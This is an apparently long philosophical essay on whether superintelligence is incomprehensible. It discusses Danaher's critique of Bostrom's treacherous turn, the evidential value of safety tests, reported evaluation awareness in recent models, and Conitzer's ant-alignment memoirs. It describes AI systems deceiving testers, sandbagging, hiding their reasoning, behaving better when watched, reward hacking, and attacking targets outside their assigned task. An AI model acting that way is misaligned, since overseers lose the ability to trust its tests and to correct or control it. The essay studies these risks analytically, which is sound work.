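A neural network is in effect a long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program gives the network an example and calculates how wrong its answer is. The program then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the error, adjusts them all a little, and repeats this many times. Suppose the network were just the formula *y* = *w* × *x*, and the correct answer for *x* = 2 were 6. When *w* is 1, the answer is 2, and when *w* is 1.1, the answer is 2.2, which is closer to 6. The program therefore raises *w* and eventually reaches 3. The program needs a measure of success, but nobody has to know the right parameters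 beforehand or have a theory of thought.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code, which students learn to understand, can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, anyone can inspect the network's millions of parameters, yet Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who felt they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog. Researchers have since worked out how some small networks work, including one that does clock arithmetic, but engineers could build working networks without that understanding.

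In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) had already proposed a similar shortcut, which was to program a child's mind and educate it instead of programming an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets.

He may have been too hopeful about how little mechanism it needs. Marcus Hutter worried in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* that evolution, with its enormous computing power, had stored something in human genes that a short program would take far too long to find again. Lillicrap and Kording's figures limit how much that could be, since human DNA holds at most about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and much of it is repetitive. Even a small amount of information can be very hard to find, as with a forgotten password. But engineers don't have to start from nothing,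 because language models learn from text by people who already had whatever evolution supplied.

### Whether the past is a good enough teacher

*Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity* makes the same reply to Landgrebe and Smith, that people can build things without understanding how they work inside. A commenter on that post objected that this misses Landgrebe and Smith's point about data. Training works reliably only if the examples are representative of the cases the network will later process, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that no sample of human life can be representative.

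Their reason is that human life is *non-ergodic*, which means that one history, however long, need not resemble the average over all possible histories. They illustrate this with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. Each coin toss multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a huge crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a win followed by a loss leaves a player with 90% of what she had. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average, while a player with equal numbers of wins and losses has 52 cents. Anyone who learned only from the crowd's average would badly misjudge what was likely to happen to a single player.

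Two lines of arithmetic describe the gamble even though it is non-ergodic, so non-ergodicity alone doesn't put something beyond mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the example is too simple, and say that real complex systems lack its recurring patterns. Their argument depends on how few patterns human life contains. If human life had none, people couldn't learn from experience either. They hold that human brains respond suitably to new situations without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. They don't show why a brain that developed in a changing world can have this ability and a trained network can't. Their formal argument shows that good results in training don't guarantee good results later, but this is also true of what people learn.

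Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on text unlike anything in their training material. The AI disproof of Erdős's conjecture about unit distances counts against this, since nobody had found the disproof before and so it couldn't have been in the training material. They could reply that mathematics has fixed rules and ordinary life doesn't. That would be a fair distinction, but it would narrow their prediction considerably.

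Much of Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper criticises the tests companies use to show progress. OpenAI stopped reporting one popular programming test in February 2026, after its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct answers, which made models look worse than they were, but some models could also reproduce the official solutions from memory, which made them look better. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests don't show that machines lack an ability.

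In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, Iris van Rooij and her colleagues claimed to have formally proved that creating human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They imagined an engineer who receives examples of situations and what people did in them, and has to find a program that predicts the behaviour better than chance.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the mistake in the proof. It allows the examples to follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including patterns scrambled by a secret code, and no method can learn all of those. But human behaviour has a lot of structure. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The same proof would show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, although a program can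 do this by averaging the brightness of the pixels. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that machines can't learn human-level cognition, and doesn't claim to have shown that they can.

### How far a score can reach

Deutsch's principle about simulation makes him certain that people can build a general intelligence, but he thinks they must first understand what thinking is. In an essay for the Oxford Martin School (2012), he called this a problem for philosophy rather than computer science and thought that only one idea might be missing.

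In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) explains why he doesn't expect training to supply that idea. A training score requires someone to specify what counts as success, but a thinker chooses and revises its own aims. It might decide halfway through a chess game to play for the most interesting position, or invent another game. Nor can a program just score candidates on how well they think, because the scorer would have to be able to think too. Deutsch makes this point about the judge in Turing's proposed test, who decides from conversation whether the other party is a person.

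A LessWrong discussion, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, takes up Deutsch's example of a program meant to explain dark matter. If the programmers list the acceptable explanations so that they can score its answers, they have already done the program's job. One reader replied that a computer could compare proposed explanations with existing data without knowing the right one. Another objected that testing proposals at random would take far too long, since a search needs some sign that it is getting closer. A third pointed out that evolution, without aiming to, had already produced beings who could pass Turing's test. This seems to be the best reply to Deutsch, because the score in natural selection was in effect the number of descendants an animal left, and the process still produced animals that could think.

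AlphaZero also shows that people can score play much better than their own. Its designers needed a way to tell who had won, but they didn't need to know which moves were good. Because it played against itself, its opponent improved whenever it did. Similarly, people could define a valid proof long before they could prove most of the theorems that interested them, so a proof checker can score attempts at problems that nobody has solved. *pAI/MSc* (2026) cites Nat Sothanaphan's account of how the AI system Aristotle resolved one such problem, number 728 on a list of Erdős's problems, with a proof in Lean.

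In both cases people only had to recognise success, or write a program that could. Where they can do neither, as with the ten-year hospital plan, Deutsch's objection still has force. A proof checker also can't assess whether a theorem is worth proving.

Another risk is that people will train machines on whatever is easiest to measure. Wegner summarises a complaint by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever that companies now design training tasks to resemble the tests they use to judge their models. Sutskever compares such a model to a student who has practised programming puzzles for 10,000 hours but has a less flexible understanding than one who has practised for 100. This kind of training could explain a high score on a familiar kind of test, but it is a weaker explanation when a model solves a problem that nobody had solved, because there was no known answer to practise.

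OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since asked Deutsch to imagine a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it solved it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he would accept this as convincing evidence. He may still be right that nobody could use such an achievement as a training score, but a machine trained on other things might manage it anyway. A machine that never chose its own problems could also be far better than people at solving the ones they gave it.

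### Simulating a mind and knowing how it works

People don't usually need a complete working copy of something to understand it. If they did, the claim that a mind can't fully understand its equal would be plausible, because a brain has no room for both a copy of itself and anything else.

*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* uses the example of a car's differential, the gears that let the outer wheel turn faster than the inner one on a bend. A simulation of every atom would show when a worn tooth was about to slip. Someone who knows only how the gears fit together can't predict the slip, but can predict exactly how the gears will turn while the teeth hold. The page also cites Deep Blue, whose programmers wrote its code by hand and understood all the principles it used, even though it could beat them easily. At least in chess, then, a machine can be stronger than people and still be intelligible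 to them.

Whether a short account exists depends partly on the subject. Lillicrap and Kording note that noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording expect general intelligence to be even harder to summarise, because it draws on so many unrelated facts. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, which nobody could work out from any principle of intelligence.

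People may be able to understand how a mind learns without being able to take in everything it has learned. In *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), Grace Lindsay considers describing a network by its layout, goal and learning rule, but notes that the description must also include the training data, which may be enormous. She hopes for a shorter description. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) points out that researchers can know every connection in an artificial network and all its training data, and still have to work out how it does what it does.

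Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that people could eventually understand intelligence itself. They point out that Lord Kelvin, one of the leading physicists of his day, still believed in 1903 that living things needed a "vital principle". Biologists later explained life without one. The example is a fair warning against giving up early, though past successes can't prove that every problem is solvable.

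The argument from regularity is better. Bees can build hives but not dams, whereas the brains that evolved to chip stone axes can also design nuclear reactors. Such a range would be very surprising if every skill had its own separate principle. The argument also uses the example of people with amnesia who repeat the same joke word for word, which suggests that a stable process produces it. Researchers have already made some old questions exact, such as what makes one hypothesis simpler than another.

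However, ChatGPT can also do many different things, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow that it may have no complete short description. The same behaviour might come from a thousand separate places in the network. A wide range of abilities is therefore weaker evidence of simple principles than the stone axe example suggests. They reply that one messy mind doesn't prove that every mind must be messy. That is true, but it doesn't help if companies build the messy kind first. People may be able to build such a machine without understanding it, which is a reason to be more concerned about superintelligence.

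### Naming something nobody can picture

Turing's approach to a similar difficulty with "thinking" suggests a reply to the objection that "superintelligence" is an empty word because nobody can imagine what it refers to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he considered the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss, and asked instead whether a computer could do well in a particular conversation game. He also thought it absurd to settle the original question by studying how people ordinarily use the word, as a Gallup poll might. His readers could understand the new question without being able to picture a machine that would succeed.

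People can define a word by what something does before they understand how it works. Biologists started using the word "gene" in 1909 for whatever carried inherited traits, but didn't learn the structure of DNA until 1953. In 1950, people could have understood the phrase "a machine that beats the world chess champion" without being able to imagine any of Deep Blue's moves. Bostrom's definition likewise describes what a superintelligence would do, and Legg and Hutter's formula can rank agents that nobody can imagine.

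But a meaningful description may not describe anything that exists. "The largest prime number" is a clear description, but Euclid proved that there isn't one. Bostrom's definition is also hard to apply where people can't agree on what good performance is, as with moral advice. And it doesn't cover personality or feelings, so someone who imagines a superintelligence as cold, lonely or bored with human company has added those traits and needs separate evidence for each.

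## Whether the argument proves too much

People who call a superintelligence incomprehensible usually go on to describe it as powerful, as dangerous or kind, and as taking some interest in people, if only as pets or raw material. They would have no grounds for these claims if it were wholly beyond human understanding. An argument *proves too much* when the same reasoning would also establish something false or something its user rejects. The snail analogy seems to have this fault, because ignorance deep enough to rule out hopeful predictions about a superintelligence would also rule out fearful ones.

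### What total ignorance would rule out

Someone who says that people could never understand a superintelligence, and says nothing more about it, doesn't contradict themselves. They are in much the same position as a woman who receives a letter in a script she can't read and says that she can't read it. One version of the objection is therefore too quick. It holds that nobody can consistently claim to know nothing about a superintelligence, because the claim is itself knowledge about it.

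Most people who make this argument go on to predict how a superintelligence would behave. Vinge compared people to rabbits and inferred that the machine would be nobody's tool. Masayoshi Son compared them to goldfish and inferred that it would look after them as people look after pet fish. Both relied on knowing how humans treat animals, which a snail doesn't know. A snail that expected gardeners to treat it as it treats lettuce would expect to be eaten, when most gardeners would rather throw it out of the garden. If a superintelligence were really as far beyond people as people are beyond snails, the comparisons with rabbits and goldfish would be about as unreliable as the snail's comparison with lettuce.

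Even if the argument is right, a superintelligence would by definition be able to do a great deal. But it doesn't follow that it would use those abilities to harm or help people. The argument also doesn't affect the claim that nobody can build such a machine, because that claim is about what people can do, not how the machine would behave.

Total ignorance would also weaken the case for caution. Bostrom observed in 1998 that people have no reason to steer towards a good outcome if they can't foresee what any present action would do. A laboratory would have no reason to expect another year of safety work to help, and its critics would have no reason to demand it.

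A cautious person might reasonably treat ignorance itself as a reason not to build the machine, since people at least know the world they have. This is a preference for the familiar rather than a prediction of disaster, and someone dying of an incurable disease might just as reasonably prefer to take the chance.

Sandberg found three ideas under the name "singularity": a turning point at which progress begins to slow down, a horizon beyond which people can't predict much, and a change into something wholly unknowable. His complaint that "unknowable" ends inquiry, as "It is the Will of God" does, was about the third. He thought this idea left many people feeling helpless, because they saw the change as all-powerful and inevitable. Hanson added that Vinge's admirers regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse what might come afterwards, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those admirers.

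Vinge fell back on his milder claim, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". He said this left the form of the later world entirely open, and he ranked several scenarios by likelihood. He put a very sudden takeoff first and no singularity at all second, the latter because people never learned to manage complex software. This doesn't quite contradict his doubts about prediction, because the ranking concerned how superhuman minds might arrive, not what they would do afterwards.

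The objection does not apply to the milder claim, which allows for partial understanding. But much less follows from that claim. People might still be able to find out what a machine was trying to do, even if it was far harder to understand than a steam engine.

### Evil and hidden reasons

John Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) took the comparison with religion much further than Sandberg had. Danaher, then a law lecturer in Galway, said that he hoped to "debug" the argument of people who worry about AI, and he had no wish to mock them. He thought that Bostrom's 2014 book defended the claim that superintelligence is dangerous with a kind of argument that some philosophers use to defend belief in God.

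Those philosophers are responding to the *problem of evil*. If God is perfectly good, knows everything and can do anything, then God would presumably allow an evil only if some greater good made it logically necessary. Philosophers call an evil without such a justification gratuitous. William Rowe's well-known example is a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody around to see it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

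1. God would not allow gratuitous evil.
2. The deer's suffering seems gratuitous, because nobody can think of a greater good that requires it.
3. So it probably is gratuitous.
4. So God probably does not exist.

*Sceptical theists* believe in God and reject the step from 2 to 3. They argue that people know only some goods and evils, and only some of the connections between them, and have no good reason to think that these are representative. God would know the rest. For all anyone can tell, the deer's suffering serves a good that no human has ever thought of.

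Replies of this kind work in some cases but not in others. If you look into a garage and see no car, you can conclude that there isn't one, but you can conclude almost nothing from seeing no fleas, because the garage would look the same with fleas in it. Sceptical theists in effect hold that God's reasons are like the fleas, in that people would not see them even if they existed.

### The treacherous turn

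Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, that it could have almost any goal, and that it would probably seek resources that people need. His critics' obvious reply was that engineers could first test the machine in a closed, simulated environment, known as a "box", and release it only after it had behaved well in many realistic trials.

Bostrom's answer was the *treacherous turn*. An AI whose goals conflict with people's may realise that it will get out of the box sooner if it is friendly, and will then behave well until it is so strong that "human opposition is ineffectual". It might also fail some of the harder tests on purpose to hide how capable it had become, or disguise its thinking in case programmers were inspecting it. It might even misbehave and let the programmers shut it down, if it had worked out that they would replace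 it with a machine with similar goals.

Danaher compares the two debates. In each, someone holds a momentous belief about a far superior mind. A critic points to something people can observe, such as the deer's suffering or the machine's good behaviour, and infers that it is what it seems to be. The believer replies that people are too limited to draw that inference about such a mind.

Danaher finds three real differences between sceptical theism and Bostrom's argument, but he doesn't think they undermine the comparison. First, God is supposed to have the greatest possible intelligence and power, while a superintelligence would only have far more than people. Second, God is supposed to have created the universe, so everything in it is evidence about God's intentions, whereas a machine would be responsible for only a little of what people see. Third, sceptical theists explain away apparent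 evil, while Bostrom explains away apparent goodness.

It is less clear how far Bostrom meant to take the argument. He might accept that some amount of testing could show a machine to be safe. Danaher concedes this but thinks the book suggests otherwise, since Bostrom uses the treacherous turn against several proposals for controlling a machine and warns readers not to interpret it too narrowly. Bostrom also holds that people should take even a fairly unlikely catastrophe seriously if it would be bad enough.

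### Absurd suspicion, or too little of it

Critics of sceptical theism argue that its scepticism extends to moral decisions and to trust in revelation. Suppose a sceptical theist finds a small child tied to a tree and left to bleed to death. She should obviously free the child and call an ambulance. But by her own account the suffering may be necessary for some greater good, so for all she knows, ending it would do harm. Other critics argue that if God may have reasons beyond human understanding, those may include reasons to lie, so believers could no longer trust what they take God to have told them.

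Sceptical theists deny that these consequences follow, and Danaher takes no side. He borrows the critics' method of combining a belief with the holder's other beliefs and seeing whether the result is acceptable.

The treacherous turn has narrower effects, because believing in a possible superintelligence should change how someone sees AI but doesn't change how they see the whole of reality. If a machine can hide its intelligence, some existing machine might already be doing so. In 2015, Danaher gave the examples of Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, which might be hiding their intelligence until people let them onto the highways and into the hospitals.

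This leads him to a *reductio*, an argument that rejects an idea because of its absurd consequences. He argues that the treacherous turn commits people to absurd beliefs, so they ought to abandon or revise it.

Danaher gives two reasons for calling the suspicion absurd. First, engineers have always inferred how a machine will behave from how it has behaved so far, and this has worked reasonably well. Second, the treacherous turn looks like David Hume's old doubt about induction, applied only to AI. Hume argued that nobody can infer that the sun will rise tomorrow just because it always has. People can see the logic of this and still make plans for tomorrow. Danaher adds that the reductio would count only against the more outlandish scenarios and restore some confidence in careful testing. It would not show that AI is safe or that deceptive machines are nothing to worry about.

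He then argues for the opposite conclusion, that Bostrom's reasoning supports even more alarm than Bostrom expresses, and calls this argument an *a fortiori*. People judge what is outlandish by what beings like themselves can do, which may be a tiny and unrepresentative part of what is possible. Danaher quotes Kevin Warwick, who asked how anyone could bargain with a machine that was "thinking in dimensions you can't conceive of". If that is the right attitude, people should shut down all AI research now and hope that nothing they have already built will turn on them. The promise of great benefits wouldn't change this, because even if a machine had helped people for years, nobody could be sure it was doing them good in the long run.

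Danaher even suggests that scepticism is easier to defend about machines than about God. An engineer's only evidence is what the machine does in an artificial environment, whereas a theist has the whole universe as evidence of God's intentions, and it would be odd to set all of it aside.

He rejects neither argument because each depends on how likely a scenario must be before people should plan for it. He calls this the modal standard, and thinks both sides still need to settle it. The case for shutting everything down succeeds if a bare possibility is enough, and the reductio succeeds if people may ignore remote possibilities, as they ignore Hume's. But people can work out how much a test should change their minds, so they don't have to choose between taking every possibility seriously and trusting whatever passes a test.

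### What a clean test is worth

Suppose engineers have 200 systems and know that 100 of them are unsafe, but not which ones. They give every system the same test, and all the safe ones pass. If all the unsafe ones pass too, a system that has passed still has a 50% chance of being unsafe. If only 20 of the unsafe ones pass, then 20 of the 120 systems that passed are unsafe, and the chance falls to about 17%.

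In general, the chance that a system is unsafe after it passes is

p × q / (p × q + (1 − p) × s)

where p is the chance that it was unsafe before the test, q is the chance that an unsafe system passes, and s is the chance that a safe one does. Starting from even odds, some other values give these results:

| Unsafe systems that pass | Safe systems that pass | Chance that a system is unsafe after passing |
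|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 17% |
| 90% | 100% | 47% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 100% | 90% | 53% |

Passing gives the engineers no evidence about safety only when unsafe systems pass as often as safe ones (q = s). It is not enough that an unsafe system *could* pass. In the last row, passing slightly raises the probability that a system is unsafe, because the unsafe systems behave carefully while the safe ones occasionally make mistakes.

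How much further testing would lower the 17% risk depends on why unsafe systems pass. If each unsafe system had an independent one-in-five chance of passing each test, three clean tests would bring the risk below 1%. But the same 20 unsafe systems may pass every time because they can recognise a test and fake good behaviour. They would then still be among the 120 after a hundred tests, and the risk would still be 17%. Danaher suggests that even a 5% or 10% chance of an existential catastrophe may be enough to take seriously. So a test can provide real information and still fall far short of justifying a machine's release.

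Bostrom's reasoning does suggest that tests will become less informative as machines improve, and so work worst on the machines that people most need to test. A weak system with bad goals will probably give itself away, so passing is some evidence that its goals are good. A very strong system with bad goals might never give itself away. Bostrom allows for a brief moment before a machine realises it needs to deceive anyone, but he thinks it could hide the evidence soon afterwards.

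None of this is a reason to suspect Watson. If there was a one-in-a-million chance that Watson was secretly plotting, and its engineers learned nothing from the test, the chance was still one in a million afterwards. The treacherous turn implies only that good behaviour could not have reassured someone who already had reason to suspect Watson. People in 2015 knew enough about how such programs worked to think it extremely unlikely that Watson had long-term plans of any kind.

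This weakens both the reductio and the case for shutting everything down, because the suspicion that Danaher calls absurd doesn't follow from the treacherous turn alone. Anyone making either argument has to estimate how likely it was, before any test, that a system had dangerous goals. That estimate has to rest on evidence other than the test, such as how engineers trained the system, what it can do, or what they find when they examine its internal workings.

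### A motive anyone can understand

Sceptical theists say that God may have a reason nobody can think of. Bostrom says the machine would behave well because it wants to get out of the box. Danaher himself explains this with an ordinary human example, in which he pretends to have no interest in a colleague's research so that the colleague will tell him everything and he can publish it first. We can explain this behaviour without supposing an inscrutable mind. People on probation in a new job also behave well while their manager is watching, and some stop when the probation ends.

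A machine can behave differently during a test without having motives of its own. In September 2015, a few months after Danaher's paper appeared, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. The cars had passed for years, but researchers had noticed the problem by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

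This also shows what is wrong with the comparison to Hume. His doubt applies equally to everything, and nobody can point to a reason why tomorrow should be different. But something in the diesel cars made them behave differently under test, and once people suspected this, they could look for it. A specific suspicion like this leads to predictions, for example that a deceptive system will behave worse when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching.

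Bostrom's claim goes beyond this ordinary sort of deception. He thinks a superintelligence could plan over a much longer period than any human deceiver, in ways people might not be able to follow. Danaher's parallel fits this claim much more closely, because the less anyone can say about how the deception would work, the less evidence there is to look for, and the more the claim resembles an appeal to reasons known only to God.

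### Models that notice the test

When Danaher wrote, it would have been eccentric to suspect an AI system of noticing that it was being tested. Developers now report this themselves in the system cards they publish about their models' abilities and risks. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes Anthropic's 2025 system card for that model, according to which the model recognised many of its safety tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well when it did. About 13% of the time, the model said that it was being tested or refused to go on.

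Anthropic's researchers then suppressed some of the internal signals that accompanied this recognition. The model mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so its awareness explained only part of its improvement. The company suspected that recognising a test led the model to give more weight to its ethical principles, and didn't think the model was trying to fool anyone. Even if that is right, the model would still behave better in tests than at other times.

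Later models have more often noticed that they were being evaluated. In June 2026 Anthropic reported significant rates of this awareness in Claude Mythos 5, and added that the model didn't always put it into words. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released that November, expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated, and did so more often than any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks this suspicion makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

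OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of pre-release tests by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting, compared with 27.7% for an earlier model, and in 50.6% when it could reason at greatest length. Apollo saw little misbehaviour, but because of this awareness and the short time it had for testing, it concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. This is close to saying that q equals s, about an actual model rather than a philosopher's hypothetical one.

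Awareness of being tested can also make bad behaviour harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned task in simulated exercises, and that it often considered in its reasoning whether the exercise was a simulation. If the model attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, these attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. But the institute also noted that, in actual incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before overstepping their limits.

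The exact percentages call for some caution. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) confirms that leading models can often recognise evaluations, but it also reports two sources of bias in how researchers measure this. Researchers test whether models can tell evaluations from records of ordinary use, and which models appear most aware can depend on which model produced those records. The results can also depend on the prompt, because one that works well with one model may do hardly better than chance with another.

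A model can notice a test without behaving differently because of it. cheema (2026) makes this point about the system card for Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during simulated conversations, and in 43% of the records an AI judge connected awareness of a test with a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness improved or worsened the model's behavior. Anyone using the test results needs to know this effect, because it determines how far q is from s.

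Testers can make the test look like ordinary use, as the researchers who caught Volkswagen did. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers take real conversations, remove identifying details, delete an older model's reply and have the new model write another. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, so it could barely distinguish the two, if at all. It correctly labelled almost 100% of traditional tests.

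OpenAI used a similar method to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged 53% fewer serious problems with the new model. The reduction was about 57% when the researchers excluded tasks where either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, so expressed awareness doesn't seem to explain the improvement, though unexpressed awareness still could.

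These simulations are good evidence about ordinary misbehaviour but weak evidence about a treacherous turn. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. More importantly, Bostrom's machine is waiting until nobody can stop it, and a replayed conversation about a spreadsheet doesn't give it that opportunity. It could pass a test that was indistinguishable from ordinary use, because it would behave well in ordinary use too.

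Danaher's reductio has lost much of its support. It relied on engineers being able to trust what they see in tests, and the companies that build the leading models now say they can't fully do so. The findings show that some models can do part of what a hidden plan would require, though not that any of them has such a plan. That is enough to make the suspicion reasonable for those models, but not for a self-driving car from 2015.

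### Knowing the ends but not the means

People who expect a treacherous turn claim to know roughly what a machine would be trying to do, but not how it would do it. If a superintelligence is beyond human understanding, it isn't obvious why its aims should be easier to know than its methods.

One principled answer is that more intelligent minds differ from weaker ones largely in their ability to find things, such as a winning move or a proof. Stating an aim often does not require this ability. A beginner who could never find Deep Blue's moves can still say that it is trying to win. Weaker minds may therefore understand a stronger mind's aims even though its skill keeps them from working out its plans.

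This shows only that people might know the aims. Showing that they do know them requires evidence about the particular machine, or an argument like instrumental convergence that applies to machines with many different aims. That argument assumes that the machine has goals and chooses effective ways of reaching them. Anyone who uses it accepts that people understand at least this much about a superintelligence, and can no longer say that people are to it as snails are to people, because a snail doesn't know that gardeners have goals.

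Partial ignorance can also be compatible with good reason to expect harm. If something were about to change the Earth's temperature by 60 degrees for its own purposes, people could expect a disaster without knowing whether the temperature would rise or fall. Human life depends on many such conditions, and most large changes to any of them would be harmful. That is a sound reason to fear a powerful machine that remade the world without regard for people. But it requires knowing that the machine would make large changes and would have no such regard. Someone who didn't know those things either would have no reason to expect harm rather than help or no effect.

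Another test is whether people who appeal to ignorance would accept the same appeal from their opponents. In 1998 Yudkowsky, then an enthusiast for superintelligence, argued that such a mind would be better than people at working out what is truly good. If it exterminated humanity, he wrote, its reasons would be so compelling that humans would agree if they were intelligent enough to follow them. Sceptical theists say almost exactly the same about God. Yudkowsky conceded that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality turned out not to be objective, and he later came to believe that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone for no good reason.

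People who dismiss a machine's good behaviour because its mind is inscrutable can't answer Yudkowsky's 1998 argument, since its bad behaviour would be just as inscrutable. They can answer it if they instead dismiss good behaviour because a deceptive machine would have a motive to behave well. Such a machine usually has no such motive to behave badly where people can see it, so bad behaviour is stronger evidence of danger than good behaviour is of safety. There are exceptions, such as a machine that attacks something because it thinks the target is fake, but people can describe and investigate them.

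## Whether beings with poorer concepts can direct a stronger mind

Conitzer expects that a superintelligence would be hard to instruct even if it did whatever people told it, because it might have options that human concepts don't cover. He develops his comparison with ants in seven short memoirs, each narrated by a human whom ants have somehow aligned with their interests.

Conitzer assumes, in the ants' favor, that the humans are willing and that whatever kind of alignment the ants choose is technically possible. He also leaves aside whether the humans deserve lives of their own, so he isn't using the memoirs to argue for freeing machines. Alignment here means that humans do what ants want by the ants' own concepts, rather than looking after ants as humans think best. The ants can communicate with humans but can't use them to improve ant brains, and Conitzer likewise assumes that people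 won't merge with AI.

### Seven memoirs

The first humans build bridges for the ant colony and spear anteaters. They do these jobs well and never do anything else. When ants begin dying in large numbers, the humans have no theory of disease, so they keep building bridges and are not especially troubled. This is alignment by a fixed set of tasks, and the ants could not include medicine because they could only ask for things they could think of.

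In the second memoir, humans freely pursue the satisfaction they get from killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, drop them beside ant colonies and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants first, which saddens the humans, but the system maximizes their average satisfaction. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. People could have foreseen the problem in the usual examples, such as a machine that turns everything into paperclips, but the ants could not have foreseen anteater farms, and nobody can explain the farms to them afterwards.

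The third memoir avoids this by letting humans study whatever they like while what they do for the ants stays much the same. They soon identify the fungus that is killing the colonies but do nothing new about it. An AI might end up like this if it learned by copying demonstrations, or if its makers forbade it to act on theories they couldn't follow.

The humans in the fourth memoir are only allowed to give advice. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed a "Scientist AI" along these lines, and *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) mentions the related idea of an ideal adviser as a way around badly worded orders. The humans in the memoir can tell the ants where food and predators are, though some ants still get eaten. They can't explain infection to the ants, so the colonies die.

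The fifth group can act on its theories only in ways the ants would recognise. The humans lead infected ants away from the colony, since ants understand changing direction. They don't use a fungicide, because it is too far beyond anything ants understand, and the fungus eventually spreads.

In the sixth memoir, the ants get real protection from a rule that humans may do anything except alter a few sacred things, chiefly the Ant Hill. Humans fill Mars and other planets with laboratories devoted to the ants' safety, and work on moving the Earth before the sun changes. The ants stay where they are and don't know what a planet is. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to settle other planets, even in slightly different hills, but the rule doesn't allow it. He also doubts that anyone could separate the sacred from the rest so neatly.

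The last memoir is by an engineer who builds spaceships for ants. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that some ants would want to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. The Council long ago gave up asking the ants and now interprets their behaviour. This resembles proposals for an AI that is uncertain what people want and learns it from what they do. It also resembles Yudkowsky's idea, which Yampolskiy quotes, that AI should carry out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". But an ant that could understand relativity would be a very different creature, so there may be no fact about what the actual ants would want. If the Council maximised ant pleasure instead, it would be following its own theory of what is good for ants.

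The second memoir is the only one in which the ants would clearly have been better off without humans. In the four memoirs where the fungus wins, it might well have killed the colonies anyway, and the ants at least had some help in the meantime. Conitzer accepts that people might settle for something like this if they admitted what they were giving up. The ants can't have both the fungicide and control over its use, because any rule that limits humans to what ants understand excludes the fungicide, and any rule that permits it leaves humans to decide what else to do for the ants.

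### A less distant machine

If the memoirs are right, many approaches to alignment are inadequate for a machine as far above people as people are above ants. Conitzer doubts that so many talented researchers are simply misguided. He suspects that they often have in mind a machine closer to human intelligence, perhaps without realising it, and he considers what kind of machine that might be.

A superintelligence might not be very far ahead of humans. For example, it might understand every subject about as well as a gifted person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then contribute usefully to its decisions, given enough effort and help. One reason to expect this would be that human minds are already near the best that minds of their kind can be, which Conitzer finds implausible because humans appeared so recently. Another would be that language and culture let people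 keep learning indefinitely. He finds this more plausible, but it would be enough only if humans could learn everything important, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. Deutsch's universality would guarantee it, but it is a conjecture.

Conitzer's evidence for a limit is that physicists have made little progress in a century towards an intuitive understanding of quantum mechanics. This is little evidence of a limit on giving instructions, because an engineer who finds quantum mechanics as baffling as everyone else does can still specify what a laser should do.

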